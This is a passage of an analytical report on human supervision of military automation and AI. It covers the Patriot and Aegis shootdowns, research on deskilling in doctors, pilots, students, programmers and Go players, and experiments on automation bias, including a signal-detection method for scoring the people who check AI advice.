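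The team traced the accidents to decisions designers had made years earlier. The designers had automated every function they could and left the rest to the operators, who mostly had to watch the system and overrule it when it was wrong. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, call this a Catch-22, because an army installs a machine that is supposed to do the job better than people can and then relies on people to notice its mistakes. Bainbridge had made much the same argument about industrial plants 20 years before.

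Vane asked about vigilance, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were watching their screen and did query the aircraft. But they didn't know enough to doubt the result. If they had known how broad the criteria were and how often IFF failed, they might have treated a silent object descending towards a friendly airbase as a possible Tornado.

The laboratory considered expertise as important as attention, and told the Army to give operators meaningful oversight of the system and to reconsider how much expertise they needed. The Army's own board of inquiry had criticised the training for favouring rote drills over critical thinking. Crews qualified for duty by carrying out the drills correctly, so they had routine expertise in shooting at incoming missiles but little adaptive expertise for cases where an apparent missile was something else. Hawley compares the crews to the software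 because both were brittle. By his reading of the research, real proficiency takes several years of full-time work, but the Army usually moved people to other jobs sooner.

The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions but wrote more about equipment. The main encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air-defence systems also shared too little data, which left a battery "very much alone". The board said the Army had trained operators to trust the software and relied on a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. It recommended more human control, along with exercises that contain surprises.

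These were investigations, not experiments, and nobody compared the crews with others who had trained differently. A working IFF reply would have saved the Tornado, so we can't calculate how much of the blame belongs to training. Hawley had held his view for 12 years before he investigated, which could have biased him but also means he didn't invent the explanation afterwards. A warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. Hawley himself thinks specialists can predict the kinds of error people will make with an automated system, but not when or how often.

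### What had changed by 2017

The Army replaced the improvised standby procedure with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It also added oversight to the chain of decisions leading to a launch. Instructors began using scenarios similar to the 2003 accidents and teaching trainees to question the system's identifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may have been the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong.

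Hawley was less impressed by the rest. Training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still left the job before they were fully proficient. In operational tests of new software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script. The United States had long required "positive human control" over such systems, but no one had clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Hawley argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the rules require.

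Brookings describes a later Army manual that allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The rule probably prevents some accidents, but it depends on how the software classifies the target. In 2003 Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the track that led to the F-18's loss as a ballistic missile, so the rule would not have required manual mode in either case.

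Hawley doesn't want to abolish the automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on controlling each shot may be overwhelmed, and people will die because the operators trusted the machine too little.

### The Navy's Aegis crews

The US Navy's Aegis combat system does a similar job at sea. It can identify tracks, recommend targets or fire by itself, depending on how the crew sets it up. Kahn and her co-authors found that the Army tended to trust the system, while the Navy tended to trust its people. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and advises sending aircraft to look at the contact.

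The same manual instructs sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if it hasn't given the correct reply and there is little time. A crew that doubts its equipment can therefore still fire on a friendly aircraft. The comparison is also limited as evidence because it draws on manuals, doctrine and accident reports, and includes no measurements of how often Army and Navy crews made mistakes under similar conditions.

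In the worst Aegis accident, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people, although Aegis had identified the plane correctly. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. In Kahn and colleagues' account, Aegis showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

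The crew may have failed to take in what Aegis showed, though, rather than knowingly overruled it. Kahn and her co-authors write that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". Under that much stress, and expecting an attack, they may have seen what they feared. Telling them to trust Aegis more would have helped only if they had taken in what it showed.

### The Gettysburg in 2024

In a more recent and less deadly Aegis case, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against drones and missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Its crew mistook a returning F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. Both people aboard ejected and survived. The crew also fired at a second F/A-18 and missed by one or two plane lengths.

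Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that a 152-page Navy investigation found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed rushed training as well as failed equipment. The ship's IFF and the data link that shares aircraft positions had both been failing intermittently. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF wasn't working. They attributed the lack of a friendly reply to the aircraft rather than to their own ship's equipment.

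The crew had also had little recent practice with the carrier group they were protecting. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew took no part in planning that day's American air strikes. The captain had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. The Navy's statement, as Janes quotes it, also cites a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", which suggests that people who might have challenged the decision did not do so effectively.

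The published findings don't show that the captain trusted an automated recommendation too much, so this case is weak evidence about automation bias. It is better evidence about mental models, because an operator needs to know the current state of the sensors as well as how the system normally behaves. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. It found that the IFF software problem also affected other types of ship.

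### Would machine learning make the crew's job different?

Patriot classified aircraft using criteria that people had written. After the Tornado accident, investigators could compare the aircraft's flight path with these criteria, see why it had met them and propose narrower ones. An instructor could use the same criteria to show trainees which friendly flights might look hostile. A machine-learning model usually has no such list of criteria, so its users have to learn from its mistakes where it fails.

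A machine-learning model may also fail in settings unlike its training data. Brookings quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the limited data used to build and test a system.

Something similar happened with Patriot, though, when its designers took logic meant for the edge of space and used it among friendly aircraft. Having written rules also didn't help the crews of 2003 much, because their training hadn't taught them how those rules could go wrong. We can't tell from these accidents whether a learned model would distinguish aircraft from missiles better than Patriot's rules did. But picking out nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights would be hard for any classifier, and a crew would still need to know how often a hostile label was false.

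The findings about the final minute of panic apply best to other fast work, such as defending a ship. An analyst looking at a parked truck can often wait for another image, and a planning staff may have hours. The extra time helps only if they know what to check, so Hawley's concern about expertise applies to them too.

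## Do people lose skills, or fail to acquire them, when AI does part of the work?

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *Failed skill formation* means never acquiring the skill because a tool did the work from the start. Many of the Patriot operators of 2003 were cases of failed skill formation, because the Army had barely taught them to judge a doubtful radar track. An analyst who spent ten years picking out vehicles in drone video before Maven arrived could suffer deskilling. A recruit who joined the team this year and has only seen the video with labels does not yet have that skill to lose.

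Researchers can look for skill loss by testing the same analysts before and after they start using AI software. To find out whether recruits who train with the software fail to acquire skills, researchers need a comparison group that learned the job without it, and such a group gets harder to find as more units adopt the software.

No published study appears to have followed military users of AI over months or years and tested what they could still do without it. The available measurements come from doctors, airline pilots, programmers, school pupils and Go players. The Pentagon can say how many people use Maven, but that number does not measure their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a general problem, since the data that organisations collect on AI show people using skills they already have and rarely show whether newcomers are developing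 any. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Experienced doctors with the software switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now analyse the camera's video and mark suspected growths on the screen, much as Maven marks a truck.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how the same doctors performed without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma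 in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done on days without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That is a steep fall for people with decades of practice, and its speed is a reason to doubt that they had forgotten what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. The cause makes no difference to a patient whose growth was missed, but a hospital could fix a lapse of attention much faster than a lost skill.

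The study also did not randomise doctors' exposure to AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more people from the waiting list, and they did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which could be partly because chance had raised those initial rates. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

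*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in a Norwegian trial with a different design. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of the doctors were fairly inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so the percentages in the table are comparable only within a row.

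| | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poland, experienced doctors** | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| **Norway, experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI withdrawn) |
| **Norway, inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI withdrawn) |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' performance hardly changed. The inexperienced doctors did better while the AI was on. Some of that gain remained afterwards, but most of the remainder disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. Three of the doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that nobody gained or lost skill overall.

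This result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval covers odds ratios from 0.76 to 1.12, or roughly a fall of five percentage points to a rise of two. That range is consistent with a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The trial also couldn't have detected a loss confined to polyps smaller than 5 mm.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear after the AI is gone. Armed forces are usually in the same position as the Polish doctors, since they keep the software in service and sometimes lose it without warning.

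The Polish row also suggests that testing software only after it has been introduced can overstate its value. Such a test would show detection rising from 22.4% without the AI to 25.3% with it, but the same doctors' rate was 28.4% before they had it. (After adjustment, the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant, so we can't conclude that the AI made detection worse.) An army that tested Maven by switching it off for a day would have the same problem, because it would be comparing the software with people who had got used to having it.

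The rest of the medical evidence on deskilling is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also describe work by Okumura and others in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. Doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, so this doesn't rule out some harm from the AI.

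### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have supervised automation for far longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation they could use, and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew.

The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the map display, some lost track of the aircraft's position. Others struggled to decide on the next navigational step or to recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

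The sample was small, and the researchers had not measured the same pilots' skills before they flew automated aircraft. The link with mind-wandering could also run the other way, since pilots who find navigation difficult may be more likely to stop paying attention to it. The pattern still matters for a headquarters, because almost all the work there resembles the part that the pilots found difficult. Building a fuel estimate or predicting the enemy's next move involves no manual skill comparable to handling an aircraft.

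Casner and colleagues also concluded that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they stay actively engaged while the automation flies, for instance by working out the next step before the computer carries it out. This is a hypothesis based on a correlation, since the researchers didn't tell one group of pilots to think ahead and another to relax.

### Beginners who have AI from the start

The best-known experiment on whether people fail to acquire skills when they use AI took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomised nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes,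 another had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, and a third had a version set up to give hints without revealing the answer.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils with only textbooks, but scored 17% lower on a later test without the chatbot. Pupils with a tutor that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as the textbook group.

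The restrictions on the tutor prevented most of the harm, but the huge advantage pupils had during practice didn't lead to any measurable learning. A training school that judged its software by trainees' scores during exercises would have rated both chatbots a great success. The pupils were teenagers at one school, and current models are much more capable than GPT-4. It's unclear whether a stronger model would do less harm, because it would make fewer mistakes but also give pupils even less reason to work through the problem.

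In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 working programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio, a software library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if they asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

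The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz (about 15%, although the paper reports 17%). They were also not significantly faster on average, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. A typical programmer ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it, and the researchers think fixing those errors taught people how the library worked. People who supervise AI most need to be able to find and diagnose errors, because they are supposed to notice when the machine's work is wrong.

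Scores differed greatly among the people who had AI. Four just had the assistant write the code, finished in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Another four repeatedly relied on it to check and fix their work, and they took 31 minutes and averaged 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%.

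These groups are very small, and the participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked good questions may already have been better or keener programmers, so telling weaker programmers to do the same might not raise their scores to the same level. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and participants paid a fixed fee for a short exercise had little reason to learn a library they might never use again. Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants, so any commercial bias would probably have pushed the results in the assistant's favour.

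People told to practice without AI may use it anyway. In the study's early trial runs on its first recruitment platform, 35% of participants told not to use AI did so. After more explicit instructions, about 25% still did.

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors performed no worse after using AI than before. This may be because a doctor with AI still gets much of the practice, having to steer the camera and examine the whole bowel, whereas a programmer who pastes a finished solution skips nearly all of it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helped such doctors detect more adenomas while they used it. The review identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for future research.

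### Why did professional Go players improve?

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. Programs of similar strength soon became available to everyone. Professional Go did not decline, which suggests that contact with a superior machine does not always weaken human skill.

Professional Go players began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman Go programs appeared, according to *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023), which used one such program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves. Choi and colleagues found a similar improvement in about 750,000 moves played around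 the public release of a strong program, with the largest gains early in the game and among younger players.

Some of this improvement could be memorisation. Opening positions recur, so a player can memorise a program's moves, and those moves will count as good decisions in a study that uses such a program to rate play. But professionals play their tournament games without AI, so whatever the source of the improvement, it is in what they can do alone. This is the strongest evidence against a general rule that AI deskills people.

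Go players use AI very differently from target reviewers. A player chooses a move in a real game, faces the consequences, and only later studies the position in private with the program, so they already have their own judgement to compare with the program's evaluation. Within seconds, the program evaluates both the move they played and the moves they rejected. The rules of Go also stay fixed, so what a player learns about a position remains true, whereas an enemy may change how it disguises launchers after a reviewer has learned to recognise the disguise.

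An army could copy some of this by having analysts record their own judgement of yesterday's images before they study the software's. But Go players can usually trust the program's evaluation because it is far stronger than any person and the goal is simply to win. Image software can't reliably establish what a truck was if nobody went to look at it, and a planning staff has no program that can evaluate a campaign plan as reliably as a Go program evaluates a move.

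Motivation may also matter, because a Go professional's income depends on playing well without AI. Competitive programming provides suggestive evidence. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for people connected with the teams for two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newer entrants who reached the collegiate contest, those whose practice shifted more towards AI tended to do better without it.

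The paper's explanation is mainly selection. A contest that tests people without AI admits those who used AI to practise more and keeps out those who used it to avoid practising. The study therefore doesn't show that expecting such a test makes anyone use AI more wisely. It does show why an average across all users can mislead, since one programmer may be improving while another who uses AI just as heavily is getting worse.

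### Junior staff work and senior judgement

Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote the comparison between Patriot and Aegis crews, applies the worry about beginners to the officer corps. In her Foreign Affairs essay *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), she argues that officers form the judgement they need in senior roles by doing junior staff work.

The bridge example shows how this might happen. A captain who builds the fuel estimate by hand learns which depots report late, and has to defend the result to a colonel who has done the same job. Fifteen years later, the captain has become a colonel, and a planner presents an option that depends on fuel arriving by Tuesday. The colonel remembers those depots and suspects the fuel will be late. If software had always produced the estimate, the colonel might have the same authority to reject the plan but less reason to question the delivery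 date.

Armed forces would find such a loss unusually hard to repair. A company short of experienced managers can hire them from a competitor, but an army promotes almost all its colonels from its own captains. A gap in what captains learn in 2026 might not become obvious until about 2040, and filling it would then take many years. As in Bainbridge's plants, the loss would stay hidden at first because the officers now in charge learned to plan by hand.

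Nobody has tested this argument on officers. The experiments with pupils and programmers make it plausible that a captain who accepts finished estimates will learn less about fuel. They are weak evidence about whether the captain will become a worse colonel, since none of them followed anyone through a career. Some staff work also teaches less than older officers believe. Repeatedly formatting a briefing builds no judgement about the enemy, and if nobody compares a captain's forecasts with events, the captain lacks the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expertise. In that case, the useful part of junior staff work may be arguing with the colonel, which a captain could also do over a draft written by AI.

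The disagreement is therefore largely about what captains will do with the draft. A captain who asks where each figure came from would resemble the programmers who questioned the code until they understood it, but one with ten minutes before the briefing will probably just pass the draft on. If the software saves an hour, the captain could use it to ask those questions, but headquarters could just as easily assign another estimate.

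### Which losses are worth accepting?

Armies have long let skills lapse when equipment made them less useful, and soldiers who keep practising an old skill have less time to learn a new one. If a program always calculates an aircraft's range correctly, a navigator who has become slow at working it out on paper has lost little. The case for letting a skill lapse is strongest where the software is better than people and almost always available, and where a person can check its output without having the skill.

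A rough calculation, with invented numbers, shows what is at stake. Suppose that an officer gets 80 of 100 estimates right by hand. Software raises this to 90, but after some years of relying on it the officer would get only 60 right without it. If the software is available for a share *a* of the estimates, the average is 90*a* + 60(1 − *a*). This is higher than 80 when *a* is more than two thirds. More generally, with a gain of G when the software works and a loss of L when it doesn't, the officer comes out ahead if:

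*a* > L / (G + L)

The formula gives every estimate equal weight. Under it, the army should let the skill lapse if the software is available more than two thirds of the time, and most office software is available far more than that. But an enemy who can jam a network will do it when the estimates matter most. If a wrong estimate does five times as much damage during an outage, L is multiplied by five, and the software has to be available for 100/110, or about 91%, of the estimates to justify letting the skill lapse. At fifty times the damage, the figure is 99%.

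The calculation also leaves out a skill's value in helping people learn another. Probasco's argument implies that an army might still want captains to build some fuel estimates by hand even if the software never failed, because the practice would teach them to judge plans. They could lose the habit of adding up the litres without much harm, but they should probably still know which depots' figures tend to be exaggerated.

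Letting experts grow rusty is different from never teaching beginners. An experienced navigator may need only a short refresher, while someone who never learned has to start from nothing, perhaps during a crisis and without an instructor who remembers the method. An army can fairly safely let its experts lose some skill if it keeps a few people in practice who could teach the rest.

### Moral deskilling

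The philosopher Shannon Vallor has made a separate claim about *moral deskilling*, most fully in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She draws on the idea, associated with Aristotle, that people become good at moral judgement by practising it. They learn by repeatedly noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it and acting on it, with real consequences. Vallor argues that if machines take over the situations in which soldiers would have practised, soldiers may not develop or keep this ability. As the paper's title suggests, she also thinks technology could help people improve their moral judgement.

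People can lose technical skill while keeping moral skill, or lose moral skill while keeping technical skill. An analyst could lose the ability to tell a crane from a launcher and still insist on knowing who lives in the house beside it. Another could identify every vehicle correctly but no longer ask whether a strike is worth the risk to the neighbours. A finding about technical skill is therefore not evidence for or against moral deskilling, whether it shows a loss, as in the study of Polish doctors, or shows that analysts kept their skills.

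Moral judgement also develops differently from the skills in those experiments. Later imagery can show whether the truck was a launcher, but not whether destroying it justified the danger to a family nearby. People learn to make that judgement by arguing with colleagues, watching how a respected commander decides, and having to answer for what they did. A more specific version of Vallor's worry is therefore that software will present the expected civilian harm as a finished number, which a reviewer can compare with a permitted limit. The vetting team may then never have the conversation in which a young officer would have learned to weigh that harm against the value of the target.

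One reply is Kahn's point about freeing people for higher-level choices. If software identifies the truck and maps the houses, the legal adviser and the commander could have more time to consider whether the strike is lawful and right, and might get more moral practice than before. The reported pace of strikes in the war against Iran is a reason to doubt that they always get that time, though the official totals don't settle it. Another objection is that practice under fire is a poor way to learn morality, since fear and anger may lead soldiers to care less about civilians.

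The case for moral deskilling so far rests on philosophical argument. No study appears to have measured soldiers' moral judgement before and after they began working with AI, or compared units with and without it. Such a study would be difficult because a questionnaire measures what people say they would do, and someone who gives good answers in a classroom may still approve the fortieth file of a shift without reading it. Researchers could instead put a lawful-looking but plainly disproportionate strike into a realistic exercise and record who objects. They would need to repeat this over several years to see whether fewer people object.

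## Do military users trust AI advice too much or too little?

A reviewer who never objects to a recommended strike may have stopped weighing the harm, or may simply believe the software is right. Writers on military AI often assume that people will defer to it until their approval becomes a rubber stamp. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says scholars repeat this claim so often that it "risks becoming conventional wisdom", although few have tested it. Three experiments, including one he worked on, have tested it with military tasks. The first studied the general public, the second West Point cadets and the third Israeli military personnel. Their results point in different directions, partly because the researchers measured different things.

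### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident about it.

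The results fitted this curve. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more showed automation bias, and that bias levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and how competent the researchers said the adviser was.

If individuals move along this curve as they learn, an army that gives everyone a one-day introduction to AI could increase automation bias. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned. People with more experience of AI may also differ in schooling or occupation. Few people at the top of the scale could say much about how AI works, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Knowledge made up a fifth of the score, and the rest came from familiarity and experience,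 which include following AI news and using applications that contain AI.

### Cadets against civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell friendly from hostile aircraft by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the image was hidden. In the five easier rounds, a careful person could still work out the answer. After most first answers, participants saw advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The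 advice was randomly right or wrong.

The researchers counted a trial as automation bias if a participant in an easier round switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. Cadets did this in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers analysed only the trials with wrong advice, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

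The gap is too large to put down to chance, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI education may explain it, and they acknowledge that they can't prove this. There are several reasons for doubt:

- **The groups answered three years apart.** The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The researchers reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, which is true. But by 2025 many students had seen a chatbot state something false with complete confidence, and that may have made them warier of AI in general.
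- **Knowing more about AI didn't predict fewer errors.** In the regression, neither AI background nor trust in AI had a significant effect. If education about AI protected the cadets, one would expect better-informed participants to have made fewer errors. (A regression that looks for a straight line could miss a curve like Horowitz and Kahn's, so this isn't decisive.)
- **The cadets were better at identifying aircraft.** They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, who would have scored about 50% by guessing. A person who recognises the aircraft has a good reason to ignore wrong advice, wherever it comes from.

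The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have only partly accounted for differences in skill. If skill explains the gap, the study better supports teaching people to recognise aircraft than teaching them about AI.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The civilians hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and it is sensible to give more weight to a tested adviser. But in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it didn't help the cadets. Similarly, knowing that a system has passed extensive tests helps a soldier only if the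 tests resembled the job, which the soldier may not know.

### What does the 44.4% count?

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians', but these figures probably don't measure aversion. The researchers conclude that people are much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. An army that believed this might spend its training time persuading soldiers to trust AI more.

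The researchers counted a trial as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had no reason to switch. The number of trials suggests that the count includes such cadets. There were 236 cadets, each with five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice:

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

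That is close to the 516 trials reported. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560 trials, compared with 1,592 reported. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, the AI would have contradicted a cadet's first answer in only about half of these rounds, however skilled the cadet was. If the researchers had counted only disagreements, they would have reported about 262 cadet trials.

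A cadet who identifies every aircraft correctly and never follows wrong advice would still have an aversion rate of 50%. The AI is right in half of the rounds, and the cadet doesn't switch in any of them because the first answer was already correct.

We can't determine from the published totals how much real aversion is left, because the estimate depends heavily on how often the cadets' first answers were right. If the AI was right in half of the 516 trials, cadets received correct advice 258 times. They didn't switch in 229 of those trials, so they switched to the correct answer in 29. If 77% of their first answers were right, as in practice, about 59 of the 258 were wrong, and cadets rejected the correction in 30 of those cases, or about half. If 85% were right, only about 39 were wrong, and cadets rejected the correction in 10, or about a quarter.

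Kahn and colleagues use their measure to argue that whatever made cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. That may be true, but the measure can't establish it because, as they acknowledge, it can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The finding on automation bias does not depend on this count, and may even understate the gap. If the civilians made more mistakes in their first answers, fewer of them started with a correct answer that wrong advice could change.

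### Scoring the person who checks

A better score for an overseer uses two rates. One is the share of wrong advice that the person overrides, called *H* for hits. The other is the share of right advice that the person overrides, called *F* for false alarms. Signal-detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, combines them:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The theory assumes that each recommendation causes the reviewer some doubt, that wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, and that the reviewer overrides a recommendation whenever the doubt passes a personal threshold. *d′* (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well the reviewer's doubts separate wrong advice from right. A reviewer whose doubts are unrelated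 to whether the advice is wrong scores 0.

Suppose three analysts each check 200 labels that say "launcher" or "not a launcher", of which 20 are wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Wrong labels overridden | Right labels overridden | *d′* | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Analyst A** | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 180 (10%) | 2.1 | 178 |
| **Analyst B** | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3 of 180 (1.7%) | 2.1 | 187 |
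| **Analyst C** | 3 of 20 (15%) | 27 of 180 (15%) | 0 | 156 |

A and C overrode labels about equally often, 34 and 30 times, but C did so at random. Accepting every label would have given 180 correct answers, so C's overrides made the result considerably worse.

A and B are equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones, but B needs more doubt before overriding. A second formula measures this threshold:

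*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

A scores 0.2 and B scores 1.1, where a higher score means more reluctance to override. B gets more labels right in total because wrong labels are rare, but it lets through 10 wrong labels, compared with 4 for A. A catches 6 more wrong labels but also overrides 15 more right ones, so A's threshold is better if letting a wrong label through does more than 15/6 = 2.5 times as much damage as discarding a right one. Most people would put the ratio far higher if a wrong label could lead to a strike on a family's lorry.

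Whether soldiers trust AI "too much" is therefore two questions. One is whether the threshold is too high or too low given the harm each kind of mistake does, which is what people usually mean by automation bias and algorithm aversion. The other is whether *d′* is low because the reviewer doesn't know enough to tell good advice from bad. Telling analyst C to be more sceptical would make C override more labels at random and do even worse. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem, because nobody had taught them when the system's identification was likely to be wrong.

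The formulas make simplifying assumptions about the shape of the bell curves, and they don't work at the extremes. For example, if a reviewer approves everything, *H* and *F* are both zero, and z(0) is infinite. The two rates are then clear enough by themselves.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) came closer to real conditions with a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel considered possible strikes based on intelligence from either the replica or intelligence officers.

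Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

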